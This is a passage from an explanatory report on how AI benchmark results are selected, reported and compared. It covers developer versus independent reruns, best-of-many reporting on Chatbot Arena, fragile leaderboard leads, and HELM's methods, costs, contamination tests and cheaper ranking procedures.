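No gap between the two sets of scores is significant, and the eight models rank in the same order on both. Epoch AI concludes that systematic overestimation is probably rare. The result is good evidence against large exaggerations on this test, such as a developer scoring the majority answer from many attempts and reporting that as an ordinary score.

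The comparison could easily miss smaller differences. A gap has to be almost twice the standard error to count as significant, which means about 4 points for Grok 4 and more than 6 for Claude Opus 4.1. Six of the eight scores reported by developers were higher than Epoch AI's, and the average gap was +0.7 points. That could be chance, or developers could have a slight advantage because they know how to run their own models. Much of the standard error comes from having only 198 questions. Since the developers and Epoch AI used the same questions, comparing their results question by question could detect smaller differences, but this would require the individual answers from the developers' runs.

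A rerun also cannot show whether a model saw the questions in training, because that would raise both the original score and the rerun score. And Epoch AI tested only one model per developer, on a benchmark where the harness does little more than ask a question and find the answer letter in the reply.

Epoch AI warns that the result may not apply to other benchmarks, and Grok 4 is an example. Its two GPQA Diamond scores are half a point apart, but its scores vary more on SWE-bench Verified, where the model needs tools and a scaffold. Zhang and colleagues found scores of 58.6 percent with SWE-agent and 72 to 75 percent with xAI's own software.

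## What missing and selected scores do to a ranking

Published scores can rank two models in the wrong order even if every score is correct and every developer runs its benchmarks the same way, because developers choose which results to publish.

### The chance of having a test in common

A direct comparison of two models requires at least one shared test. If two developers each pick three of HELM's 16 core scenarios at random, they have about an even chance of sharing none. The second developer can pick three scenarios in 560 ways, which divide as follows.

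| Scenarios in common | Ways out of 560 | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 286 | 51% |
| 1 | 234 | 42% |
| 2 | 39 | 7% |
| 3 | 1 | 0.2% |

Only one pair in 14 shares more than one scenario.

Real developers tend to pick the popular tests. If five of the 16 scenarios are popular, and each developer reports two of those and one of the other 11, the chance that two developers share no scenario falls to 3/10 × 10/11, or 27 percent. If each developer picks all three from the popular five, any two developers share at least one. This is why GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 have so many capability benchmarks in common.

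Overlap can also shrink when groups of developers favour different tests. If Chinese developers picked only from one half of the 16 scenarios and Western developers only from the other half, no Chinese model would share a test with a Western one, although every model would still have three results. The real division is much less strict, but some of the Indian developers' tests come close to this.

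### True scores, wrong order

Two invented models take the same four tests under the same conditions.

| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82 | 74 | 58 | 46 | 65 |
| B | 78 | 70 | 66 | 62 | 69 |

B is ahead by four points. Suppose each developer publishes only the scores from the two tests on which its model wins. A's published scores are 82 and 74, which average 78, and B's are 66 and 62, which average 64. A now appears to lead by 14 points.

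The effect of missing scores on a ranking depends on why they are missing. Suppose each developer had instead chosen two tests at random. B's published average would be higher in 23 of the 36 possible combinations, A's would be higher in ten, and the two would be equal in three. The order would be wrong more than a quarter of the time, but random selection would not bias either average, so the expected averages would still be 65 and 69.

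When developers choose which scores to publish, the errors all make the model look better. A's unpublished scores are missing not at random, and they average 52, far below its published average of 78. Gathering scores for more models does not fix this, since every developer's selection raises its own average.

Averaging published scores is therefore unsafe, as it was for Birch and Cedar, whose averages came from tests of different difficulty.

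Comparing models only on the tests that both have taken can also mislead. The example above has no such tests, but suppose each developer publishes its model's two highest scores, without looking at the rival's. For both models these are Tests 1 and 2, and A leads by four points on each. A reader who compares these scores concludes that A is better, although B leads by four points over all four tests. The shared tests were the two easier ones because each developer published only its model's highest scores.

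Restricting a comparison to shared tests can also leave very few models to compare. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026), a study of how nine models handle conversations in European languages, compared its ranking with rankings from published scores. Several developers had not reported the benchmarks, so the comparisons cover only five models. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for no relation and −1 for opposite orders, was 0.60 with Chatbot Arena, 0.40 with GPQA Diamond, 0.20 with Humanity's Last Exam and 0.00 with BrowseComp. Five models form only ten pairs, so reversing one pair changes τ by 0.2, and two unrelated orders would have a τ of 0.60 or higher about 12 percent of the time. The study treats the values as descriptive.

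All this assumes that an equal average of the four tests gives the right order, but the right order depends on what the model is for. Someone who needs only the skill in Test 1 should choose A. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) repeatedly built tests of 1,000 questions from a larger pool, using four different mixes of subjects. Changing the mix reversed the order of some pairs of models even when the overall ranking stayed broadly the same. A developer that selects benchmarks also chooses such a mix.

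### Gaps that nobody intended

Small accidental gaps can also change a model's rank. *SlopBench* (2026), which ranks 18 models by how repetitive their writing is, was missing only 232 of its intended outputs (1.15 percent), but these were concentrated in three models. GPT-5.6 Luna had no outputs for six of the 27 workplace-chat scenarios, and Muse Spark 1.1 had none for five essay scenarios. The published scores are averages of the available outputs.

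The makers also rescored the models using only the scenarios that all 18 had completed. The top and bottom of the ranking did not change, but seven models in the middle moved, each within the range of ranks already published for it. This check doesn't show which order is better, because dropping scenarios changes the test for every model, including the 15 that had no gaps.

### Publishing the best of several attempts

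A developer can also run several versions of a model on the same test and publish only the highest score. If ten versions are equally good, their scores differ only by luck, so the published score is the luckiest of the ten.

Suppose that the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution (the bell curve). Each version has an 84 percent chance of scoring less than one standard deviation above the true value. The chance that all ten do so is 0.84¹⁰, or about 18 percent, so the best score will usually be more than one standard deviation too high. The exact expected value for the best of N versions, in standard deviations, is

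∫ x · N · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(N−1) dx,

where φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x and Φ(x) is the share of the curve below x.

| Versions tested | Expected height of the best score above the mean, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 1.87 |
| 50 | 2.25 |

If a developer tests ten versions of a model, each with a true score of 70, and publishes only the best result, the published score will be about 73.1 on average when measured scores have a standard deviation of 2 points. A rival with a true score of 72 that is tested once will probably rank lower. Going from one version to ten raises the expected best score by 1.54 standard deviations, and the next 40 versions add only 0.71.

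The versions may be different candidates for release, or one model run repeatedly with different prompts or random seeds. Scores from the 23 identical runs of LiveMCPBench, the tool-use test, had a standard deviation of 5.4 points. Someone who ran it ten times and kept the best result could expect to gain about 8 points over the average run without changing anything. The gain is smaller on tests with steadier scores. Luck in the choice of questions affects all versions in much the same way, so it contributes less to the difference between them.

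Selection of this kind happens even when nobody hides anything, because a leaderboard puts the highest score at the top. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, call this the winner's curse and estimate its size. On SWE-bench Verified, they looked at 173 entries, each a model with its scaffold, on 500 tasks. Their method treats the 500 tasks as a sample of all the tasks that the benchmark could have contained:

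1. Draw 268 tasks at random from the 500, allowing repeats, and rank the entries on those.
2. Note how far the winner's score on this draw exceeds its score on the full set.
3. Repeat 5,000 times, average the excess, and scale it down to allow for the smaller number of tasks.

Two entries tied for first place with 79.2 percent, and subtracting the estimated excess of 0.9 points leaves 78.3 percent. The record on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points. The two leaders came first in only 30.5 and 29.0 percent of the draws, and the third-place entry came first in 26.4 percent. Xu and colleagues put 13 entries in a top group whose order the test cannot determine.

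Across 14 benchmarks, the correction for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. To test the method, Xu and colleagues chose winners using half of a benchmark's tasks and scored them again on the other half. The correction cut the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. However, the correction uses only the listed entries, so it cannot account for versions that a developer tried but never submitted.

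### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

The best-known dispute about selective reporting concerns such unsubmitted versions on Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote between the answers of two unnamed models. The operators turn the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each language model a strength π and sets the probability that model i beats model j at πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ). Leaving ties aside, a model with a 100-point lead on the published scale wins about 64 percent of the votes, and one with an 11-point lead wins 51.6 percent.

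*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) accused the site of letting a few large developers test many versions privately and publish only the best. Eight of the 13 authors worked at Cohere or its research arm, Cohere Labs. The others were at Princeton, Stanford, MIT, the University of Waterloo, the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. The paper acknowledges that Cohere's models compete on the leaderboard and explains that the study grew out of the company's experience of submitting them.

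From January to March 2025, the team collected 5,864 "battles", the site's term for comparisons, and asked the anonymous models who had trained them. They traced 64 private models to ten organisations. Meta had 27 on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, or 43 including the image leaderboard, and Google had ten. The models' answers are imperfect evidence, since some experimental systems run by the site's own operators said they were ChatGPT, and two of the 27 attributions to Meta rest on a single reply. However, the operators did not challenge the count in their published response.

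The two sides disagree about how much private testing raises a score. The published estimates differ partly because they measure different things.

| Estimate | Private versions | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, summary box | 10 | About 100 |
| Singh and colleagues, main text of the revised paper | 20 | About 50 |
| Singh and colleagues, appendix, identical versions | 50 | 17.7 |
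| Singh and colleagues, appendix, versions of differing quality | 50 | About 56 |
| Operators, effect of luck alone | 50 | About 11 |

The 100-point figure seems to be left over from an earlier draft, since the revised text gives half the gain for twice as many versions. LMArena, which runs the site, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the original simulation drew numbers from a bell curve whose width the researchers had chosen. A wider curve would have produced a larger gain. *Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned technical note from the operators' side, adds that the simulation mixed up luck with real differences between versions. It also argues that helping a developer find its best version is part of a benchmark's job.

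Singh and colleagues and the operators get similar estimates of the gain from luck alone. Singh and colleagues calculate that after n votes a score has a standard deviation of about 347/√n points, or 6.3 after 3,000 votes. They multiply this by √(2 ln N), where N is the number of versions. For 50 versions this gives a gain of 17.7 points, but the approximation is too high when N is this small. The exact multiplier of 2.25 gives 14 points. The operators' simulation gave about 11.

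Most of the larger gain is real. In the appendix, the versions' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. Adding the noise gives √(20² + 6.3²), or 21 points, so the best of 50 would score about 47 points above the average version. About 43 of those points would come from strength on the Arena and about 4 from luck. If old and new votes count equally, 3,000 votes collected after release cut the luck portion in half.

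Singh and colleagues also tried the tactic on the real site. In March 2025 they submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had an error range of about 20 points either way. If these are the usual 95 percent ranges, two identical models would differ by about 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is not unusual. LMArena also noted that the ranges overlap. But the test shows that a developer with two entries could have picked the one that ranked higher.

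Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models ranked between them. This gap is about twice its standard error, so some of it probably reflects a difference in quality. Both versions had been serious candidates for release, so they are a fairer example of what a developer stands to gain. However, a single pair is weak evidence of the typical size of the gain.

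LMArena is right that luck explains only a small part of any large gain, but this doesn't fully answer the complaint. A developer that tests 27 versions can find its strongest one, while a developer that tests only one has to guess which to release. The ranking may therefore be accurate for the released models but a poor guide to which developer builds better models in general. LMArena says any developer could submit as many versions as the site had room for, and that it had run nine private tests for Cohere since January 2025. However, some of Cohere's entries were part of the experiment, and Singh and colleagues saw no private models from academic laboratories.

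A version that does well on the Arena may also be tuned to its voters. Meta entered a version of Llama 4 customised for human preference, and the Arena's operators said Meta should have made that clearer, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). To test how far such tuning could go, Singh and colleagues trained a small Cohere model on different mixtures of data. With no Arena data, it won 23.5 percent of comparisons against a Llama model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts drawn from the site. When 70 percent of the training examples came from the Arena, it won 49.9 percent, while its MMLU score fell slightly, from 66.5 to 65.9. LMArena objects that a language model judged ArenaHard, so the result does not measure what human voters would do. It is still a good example of a real gain on one test that did not carry over to another.

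### Models that drop out of the comparison

The Arena also has a problem with missing comparisons. The Bradley-Terry model can rank two language models that were never compared directly if both were compared with a third. The ranking becomes unreliable if the language models split into groups with no comparisons between them, or if the kind of question changes after some models have been removed.

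Singh and colleagues simulated the second case with four invented models and two kinds of task. Model B beat model D 90 percent of the time on the first kind but only 20 percent on the second. The battles were mostly of the first kind at the start, then shifted to the second. Removing D halfway through changed the whole ranking, placing A and D too low and B and C too high. Because the win rates were invented, the simulation shows that this distortion can happen but doesn't measure its size on the real site. The site did have both changing tasks and models dropping out. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9 percent in April 2023 to 43.5 percent in January 2025, and 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped receiving battles by spring 2025, though the operators had officially listed only 47 as retired.

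A score matrix has the same weakness. If Alder beats Birch on a mathematics test and Birch beats Cedar on a coding test, we can't conclude that Alder beats Cedar on either test.

### What the operators changed

Singh and colleagues asked LMArena to publish the score of every version tested, stop developers from withdrawing results, and limit each developer to perhaps three private versions at a time. LMArena instead added a sentence to its *Chatbot Arena Policy* that explicitly allows all developers to test multiple versions before release.

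Arena's policy of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets developers test several unreleased versions, see the results privately and withdraw a model. If a model was tested anonymously before its release, Arena marks its score as preliminary until the model has enough new votes. In their first reply, the operators had proposed this label only for developers that tested more than ten models in parallel. A developer that wants a score listed at an early release must also confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release, which addresses the problem with Llama 4. Arena now also keeps a public list of retired models. Another version of the policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, has the same rules on private testing.

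Arena now also shows, beside each model's rank, the best and worst ranks that the error ranges allow. These changes address most of the luck and some of the confusion about which model was tested. Developers can still choose among the versions they tested, and the public still cannot see how many they tried or how the others scored.

### How easily a lead disappears

A complete table of scores can still give weak support for calling one model better. Oh (2026), in *Position*, took ten public leaderboards and compared the top models on each in pairs. For every pair, he applied three tests to the model with the higher average:

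| Test | How to calculate it | The lead fails if the result is |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Average lead across tasks, divided by the standard deviation of the lead | 0.2 or less |
| Consistency | Share of tasks on which the leader wins | 60 percent or less |
| Stability | Smallest share of tasks whose removal wipes out the lead | 20 percent or less |

Oh calls a lead fragile if it fails at least one of these checks. In the example of the invented models A and B, B's lead on the four tests is −4, −4, 8 and 16 points, an average of 4 with a standard deviation of 9.8. The ratio of the average to the standard deviation is 0.41, which is large enough to pass. B also passes on stability, because 25 percent of the tests (Test 4) must be removed before the models are level. But B wins only two of the four tests, which is too few, so its lead is fragile.

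More than half of the leads Oh examined were fragile. That figure includes leaderboards for speech recognition, video generation, spreadsheet-like data and forecasting, where as many as 74.7 percent of leads were fragile. The share was lower on the two leaderboards for language models.

| Leaderboard | Pairs with a fragile lead |
|---|---|
| HELM MMLU, top 20 models | 39.5% |
| LiveBench, top 20 models | 44.2% |

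These two rankings are more stable than the other eight, and Oh describes them as tending to be stable. Still, roughly two in five leads between top-20 models on either leaderboard are fragile. Rankings are least dependable among the leaders, where developers compete for the title of best model. On HELM MMLU, 53.3 percent of leads among the top ten models were fragile, compared with 20.5 percent among the top 60.

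The stability test is the most relevant to missing scores because it measures how many results someone would have to leave out to erase one model's lead over another. On HELM MMLU, removing 11 or fewer well-chosen subjects out of 57 erased the lead in 35 percent of model pairs. Developers leave out a much larger share of the available benchmarks than 11 out of 57.

The thresholds are conventions, and Oh does not present them as requirements. Lowering the consistency threshold from 60 to 50 percent reduces the fragile share only to 35.3 percent on HELM MMLU and 36.3 percent on LiveBench. A fragile lead can also be useful, since a model that wins narrowly on most subjects and loses badly on one may be the right choice for someone who doesn't need that subject.

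Oh argues that adding tasks would not help, because the fragile share on HELM MMLU was no lower with all 57 subjects (39.5 percent) than with seven (30.0 percent). This evidence is weaker than it looks, because with only seven subjects, luck exaggerates the winner's lead and more leads pass the test for size. A low fragile share on a benchmark with few subjects may therefore reflect noise.

### Conclusions that survive partial reporting

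If two models are tested on the same 500 tasks in the same way and one scores 60 percent and the other 40, the first is better at those tasks, whatever other results the developers withheld. The standard error of the difference is about 3 points, so neither chance nor picking the best of ten runs would explain a 20-point gap. A different scaffold might, so the conditions have to match. Any of these three factors could explain a gap of two points.

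A high score also remains evidence of what a model can do. If a model solves 90 percent of new and difficult mathematics problems, its unpublished failures in chemistry don't make that result less impressive, but they do matter once the developer calls it the best model overall.

Averages hold up much worse. Suppose two models each have published results on a share c of an agreed list of tests, scored from 0 to 100, and nothing is known about the rest. In the worst case, the apparent leader scores 0 on all its missing tests and its rival scores 100. The lead is certain to survive only if the gap between the published averages is more than

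100 × (1 − c) / c points.

With 90 percent coverage, a model's lead in the published averages has to be more than 11 points to guarantee that it would still lead if no scores were missing. With 80 percent coverage, the lead has to be more than 25 points, and with 50 percent, more than 100, which is impossible. A's 14-point lead is based on only half of the tests, so it doesn't guarantee that A would lead on all of them.

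Models that do well on some benchmarks usually do well on others, so missing scores usually change the broad order less than the worst case suggests. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, collected 5,371 scores that developers had reported for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks, which covered 10.3 percent of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They hid whole families of related benchmarks, ranked the models on the remaining scores, and compared that ranking with the hidden results. In their broader comparison, the rank correlation averaged 0.80, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A simpler method, putting each benchmark on a common scale and averaging the scores, gave 0.77.

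A sparse table can therefore separate strong models from weak ones fairly well, but it is unreliable for ordering models that rank close together, since a correlation of 0.80 allows many reversed pairs. Lin and Lin could also test their ranking only against scores that developers had chosen to publish. If developers tend to withhold unexpectedly bad results, the ranking would agree less with the full set of scores, and outsiders cannot measure the difference without the withheld scores.

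## Running every model on the same tests: HELM's method, cost and limits

The most direct way to fill the gaps in a table of published scores is to run the missing tests. Liang and colleagues did this in 2022 by running 30 models on HELM with the same questions and prompts, which raised coverage of the core scenarios from 17.9 to 96.0 percent.

### How HELM tests a model

Liang and colleagues started HELM from a description of what one could measure, whereas most earlier collections of tests started from existing datasets. They described each scenario by its task, its language, the kind of text it uses, who wrote the text and when. The scheme includes scenarios that HELM doesn't test, such as answering questions about doctors' current clinical notes in English or detecting toxic Arabic tweets from Egypt, so readers can see what the benchmark leaves out.

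HELM's team did not have the resources to test every combination of task and domain, so it chose 16 core scenarios that cover tasks and domains separately. HELM can therefore miss a weakness that appears only in a combination it didn't test, such as poor detection of toxicity in text written by a marginalised group.

On each scenario, the team measured up to seven things:

| Metric | What it measures |
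|---|---|
| Accuracy | How good the answers are |
| Calibration | Whether the model's probabilities match how often it is right |
| Robustness | Accuracy after changes to the text such as typing errors |
| Fairness | Accuracy after changes such as a switch of dialect |
| Bias | Whether the model's text favours some groups, such as one gender |
| Toxicity | How often the model's text is offensive |
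| Efficiency | How much time and computing the model needs |

HELM measured 98 of the 112 possible combinations of its 16 scenarios and seven metrics (87.5 percent). One of the metrics is calibration, which is how closely the probabilities a model gives its answers match how often they are right. If a well-calibrated model gives each of 100 answers a probability of 0.8, about 80 of them are right.

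HELM gave every model the same prompts, typically with five solved examples and, where the task needed one, a short instruction. The examples stayed the same for every question in a scenario, as they would for a user who has only a few. This makes scores depend more on which examples were chosen, so HELM ran the tests three times with different examples each time.

Liang and colleagues used simple, generic prompts instead of searching for the wording that suited each model best, because they wanted to know how models respond to ordinary users. They also published every prompt and output, so anyone who doubts a score can read the answers behind it.

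### Mean win rate

HELM's scenarios use different measures of accuracy, and it makes little sense to average the percentage of correct answers with a score for the quality of a summary. HELM therefore ranked models by mean win rate. For each scenario, this takes the share of the other models that a model beats, and then averages the shares:

mean win rate = (1/S) × Σ (number of other models beaten on scenario s) / (M − 1),

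where S is the number of scenarios and M the number of models. A model that comes first on everything has a mean win rate of 1, and one that comes last on everything has 0.

Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *HELM Lite*, the announcement of a shorter version of the benchmark, point out a drawback. A mean win rate has no meaning by itself because it depends on which other models are in the comparison. Here are three invented models on five tests:

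| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Test 5 | Mean win rate | Without Hazel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elm | 70 | 72 | 68 | 80 | 75 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Fir | 74 | 75 | 71 | 60 | 55 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Hazel | 40 | 45 | 50 | 66 | 61 | 0.2 | – |

Elm beats Hazel on every test. Fir beats both on Tests 1 to 3 but comes last on Tests 4 and 5. Elm leads when all three models are in the table. If we remove Hazel, the weakest, Fir leads, although Elm's and Fir's test scores haven't changed.

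*Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models*, a study of HELM's results by IBM researchers, found that removing a low-ranked model sometimes changed the leader. Mean win rate also ignores margins, so Fir's three-point win on Test 3 counts as much as Elm's 20-point win on Test 4.

### What the team got and what it cost

Liang and colleagues explain 18 missing results among the 448 cells in their table of models and core scenarios. Ten are missing because HellaSwag and one of the MS MARCO scenarios require probabilities, which they could not get from five models, including T5 and YaLM. The other eight are missing because of faults in AI21 Labs' service. That leaves 430 cells, or 96.0 percent. HELM raised the average number of core scenarios per model from 2.9 to 15.4.

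The whole evaluation, including the scenarios outside the core, took 4,939 runs, each testing one model on one scenario. The models processed 17.4 million queries and about 12.2 billion tokens. Running the commercial models cost $38,001 at the prices of the time, and running the open ones took about 19,500 GPU hours (hours on one graphics processor). The cost varied greatly between models.

| Model | Cost of testing |
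|---|---|
| J1-Jumbo (AI21 Labs) | $10,926 |
| text-davinci-002 (OpenAI) | $9,337 |
| ada (OpenAI's smallest GPT-3) | $169 |
| BLOOM (BigScience) | 4,200 GPU hours |
| GPT-NeoX (EleutherAI) | 540 GPU hours |

The dollar total is probably too low. The prices listed for individual models add up to $43,230, which is $5,229 more than the stated total. The difference is exactly three times the $1,743 listed for each of Cohere's four models, so the team may have counted that price once instead of four times.

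These figures also leave out the largest expense, which was labour. According to Bommasani and colleagues, 50 people worked on HELM for a year. Much of the computing was free, because OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs donated credits, Anthropic and Microsoft gave access to closed models, and the company Together provided the infrastructure for the open ones. Google helped to fund the project, which tested two of Google's models. The published outputs make it harder for such support to influence the results unnoticed. A university without connections to these companies could not easily have repeated the work.

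### Findings that needed a full table

Because nearly every model now had a result on nearly every test, the HELM team could compare models that had previously shared few tests or none. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 ranked first for accuracy, with a mean win rate above 0.9. TNLG v2, a model from Microsoft and NVIDIA with 530 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), ranked second. Anthropic-LM ranked third with only 52 billion parameters.

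Liang and colleagues attribute the success of text-davinci-002 and Anthropic-LM to instruction tuning, which is further training on instructions and human feedback. The evidence is only suggestive, because no other models in the comparison had been instruction-tuned except some much smaller OpenAI ones, and the developers had not disclosed exactly how they tuned the two large models.

HELM also measured calibration, which developers seldom reported. More accurate models were better calibrated on OpenBookQA but worse calibrated on HellaSwag, even though both test common sense. Someone who checked calibration on only one of these tests would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

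Some of HELM's findings required no special access. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about books and film scripts, text-davinci-002 scored 74.4, while the best previous score the team knew of was 67.4, from a model built for answering questions. The dataset was public and anyone could pay to use text-davinci-002, but apparently nobody had tested it on NarrativeQA before.

A high accuracy score also didn't mean that a model could handle altered text. On the same dataset, TNLG v2 had the third-highest accuracy, at 72.6 percent, but its accuracy fell to 38.9 percent when the team introduced changes such as typing errors.

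### Limits of a common test

Ten of the 30 models were open, but access to the other 20 depended on a company's commercial service or its permission. Liang and colleagues could not get access to some models they expected to be highly accurate, such as PaLM and DeepMind's Chinchilla. Including these models might have widened the gap they found between open and closed models.

Identical prompts also favor some models over others. BigScience designed T0++ to work without solved examples, yet HELM gave it five. Google did not design T5 to learn from examples in a prompt or to follow instructions. HELM therefore tested T5 and Anthropic-LM on common benchmarks, which their original papers had not done, but in a format that suited Anthropic-LM much better. Liang and colleagues suggest that developers should state how others ought to test their models, but if every developer did so, the test conditions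 would differ again.

The team did not know what most of the models had been trained on, so it could not rule out that a model had already seen the test questions. It marked the cases where developers had disclosed that this had happened.

HELM's core scenarios are in English. YaLM, which Yandex trained on a lot of Russian text, won fewer than a quarter of its comparisons with other models despite having 100 billion parameters. This result is weak evidence of how useful it was to Russian speakers.

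Testing every model under the same conditions doesn't fix a faulty dataset. Evaluators usually score a news summary by comparing it with a reference summary from the dataset. Liang and colleagues asked people to judge summaries, and the judges rated the models' summaries above the references in the two standard datasets. A model could therefore lose points for writing a better summary than the reference.

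### Small models that learned the answers

HELM's datasets are public, which makes it easy to check but also lets people cheat easily by training a model on the test. In *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025) trained very small models on the test questions and answers of HELM Lite. They used versions of BART, T5 and GPT-2, all older designs with fewer than 250 million parameters.

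In one version of the experiment, a model was trained on nine of the ten scenarios and then tested on all ten. The table compares the score of a 69-million-parameter version of BART with the best score on HELM's public leaderboard on 1 May 2025.

| Scenario | Best leaderboard score | Small BART |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 80.9 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 88.5 |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 86.3 (GPT-4o) | 86.5 |
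| LegalBench (legal reasoning) | 75.7 (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 99.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 95.6 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 98.0 |
| NaturalQuestions, without a supporting text | 50.2 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 99.8 |
| OpenBookQA (not in its training) | 97.2 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.0 |

It also beat the leaders on the other four scenarios it had trained on. If a model beats every rival on nine scenarios and loses to all of them on the tenth, its mean win rate is 0.9, about what text-davinci-002 had in 2022. OpenBookQA questions have four options, so guessing would give about 25 percent, and a score of zero means the model did not produce answers in the right form.

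In the other version, the models were trained on one scenario and tested on the remaining nine. After training on MMLU, the same small BART scored 89.7 percent on it and less than 3 percent on everything else.

Hasan and colleagues deliberately built the worst case. They compared their scores with the leaderboard's but did not show that anyone on it had cheated. A real developer would be more likely to let some test questions slip into a large training set, which would raise a capable model's scores by less and not produce a score of zero that gave the cheating away. They propose adding private or changing tests to the public ones, but outsiders would then lose the ability to read the questions and check the marking, which is one of HELM's main strengths.

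### From one benchmark to many leaderboards

HELM's team replaced most of its 2022 core scenarios within 13 months. HELM Lite, released in December 2023, kept five of the 16: NarrativeQA, both forms of NaturalQuestions, OpenBookQA and MMLU. It added tests of medicine, law and translation, and moved two mathematics tests into the main list.

The HELM Lite team also cut most of the seven metrics. It dropped the simple tests of robustness and fairness because their results had closely followed accuracy. It stopped measuring calibration because the developers of many newer commercial services no longer revealed the model's probabilities, which outsiders need for this measurement. The team also dropped the MS MARCO test because it was very expensive to run.

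HELM Lite, the new version, covered 31 models and ranked GPT-4 first. GPT-4 Turbo ranked lower, and the team attributed this to it following instructions less well. HELM Lite marks a correct answer wrong if it is in the wrong format, which is reasonable when a program has to read the answer but much less so when a person does.

The HELM project then split into separate leaderboards. Stanford CRFM came to treat HELM Capabilities and HELM Safety as flagships, and researchers used the same software to test models for images, audio and medicine.

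Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025) introduced a leaderboard of seven Arabic tests, which partly answers the complaint about English. Arabic.AI, a company that helped produce the leaderboard, also made the model that came first overall and on six of the seven tests. This overlap doesn't mean the result is wrong, and readers can inspect every answer. The evaluators also switched off models' extended reasoning and excluded models that cannot work without it. This made conditions more equal, but the ranking omits some models that people use.

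An earlier leaderboard, HELM Long Context, shows that the 2022 problem of developers reporting results on different benchmarks had returned for models that handle long inputs. By September 2025, several developers were advertising models that could take in a million tokens or more. Stanford CRFM listed the evidence of this ability published by five of them.

| Developer | Long-text tests reported for its models |
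|---|---|
| Amazon | Needle in a Haystack and ZeroScrolls SQuALITY for two models, none for a third |
| Google | An internal version of MRCR |
| Meta | MTOB and an unspecified version of Needle in a Haystack |
| OpenAI | OpenAI's version of MRCR, and Graphwalks |
| Writer | OpenAI's version of MRCR |

In both Needle in a Haystack and MRCR, a model has to find particular passages in a very long text. Of five developers, only OpenAI and Writer had clearly reported results on the same test. Stanford CRFM called the published results "neither comprehensive nor comparable" and ran 11 models on the same five tasks.

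OpenAI's GPT-4.1 came first, with an average of 0.588. The next four models scored between 0.530 and 0.519, and each task had only 100 items, so chance could easily have changed their order. The ranking was similar to the one on HELM Capabilities, with a rank correlation of 0.90, so for these models, rank on the general leaderboard was already a fair guide to performance on long texts.

Under Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers have maintained HELM as time allows since 1 June 2026, and they will add no new evaluations to its leaderboards. The software still works and people can add important new models to it, but anyone who wants scores for those models has to run the tests themselves. Some tests may break as companies change their services or withdraw old models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra three months after the change, so the leaderboards will not include it.

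HELM also never replaced developers' own reporting. The most popular entries in the 2025 announcements that Baack and colleagues studied are individual benchmarks such as GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro. HELM includes versions of both, but a developer can report either one without using HELM's prompts or results. Counts of benchmark names therefore do not show how often developers quote HELM's scores.

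### Getting the same ranking from fewer questions

HELM could test every model more cheaply, because it used far more questions than its ranking needed. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models*, a paper from IBM, repeatedly recalculated the ranking of 37 models from random samples of HELM's results. The ranking was nearly the same with a tenth of the questions per scenario, and the models still fell into the same small groups with one four-hundredth.

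With 100 questions, a score near 50 percent has a standard error of roughly 5 points, which is too large for comparing two models on one scenario. The average of 16 such scores has a standard error of roughly 5 / √16, or 1.25 points. A sample too small to compare models on any single test can therefore be large enough to rank them overall.

Cutting whole scenarios worked badly. The IBM team found that a different but equally valid choice of 16 scenarios would quite likely have changed HELM's ranking and its winner. Someone with a small budget should therefore keep every scenario and ask fewer questions in each, which also gives better coverage.

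Even the full benchmark could not reliably tell which of two neighbouring models ranked higher, and the IBM team calls it "pointless" to discuss which one is on top. When the datasets were resampled, neighbouring models at the top of the ranking swapped places about 22 percent of the time, or 14 percent if each dataset counted separately instead of being merged into a scenario first. For models two places apart, a quarter of the computing was enough to keep the average error below 5 percent.

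The team used these results to design a procedure called Flash-HELM. It tests models near the top of the ranking, where people care most about the order, on more questions and the rest on few. This reduced computation by up to a factor of 200 with small changes in the ranking, and the HELM project adopted it. At one hundredth of the original cost, testing J1-Jumbo would have cost about $109.

In 2025 Stanford CRFM added a method that chooses questions to suit the model. It uses the Rasch model, a formula from educational testing that gives every language model an ability θ and every question a difficulty d:

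P(correct answer) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − d)).

If a model's ability equals a question's difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50 percent. If ability exceeds difficulty by 3, the chance is 95 percent, and the answer provides little information because the evaluator could have predicted it. The information in an answer is P × (1 − P), which is 0.25 in the first case and 0.045 in the second, so one of the harder questions provides more information than five of the easier ones. After each answer, the software updates its estimate of the model's ability, θ, and picks the most informative question that remains.

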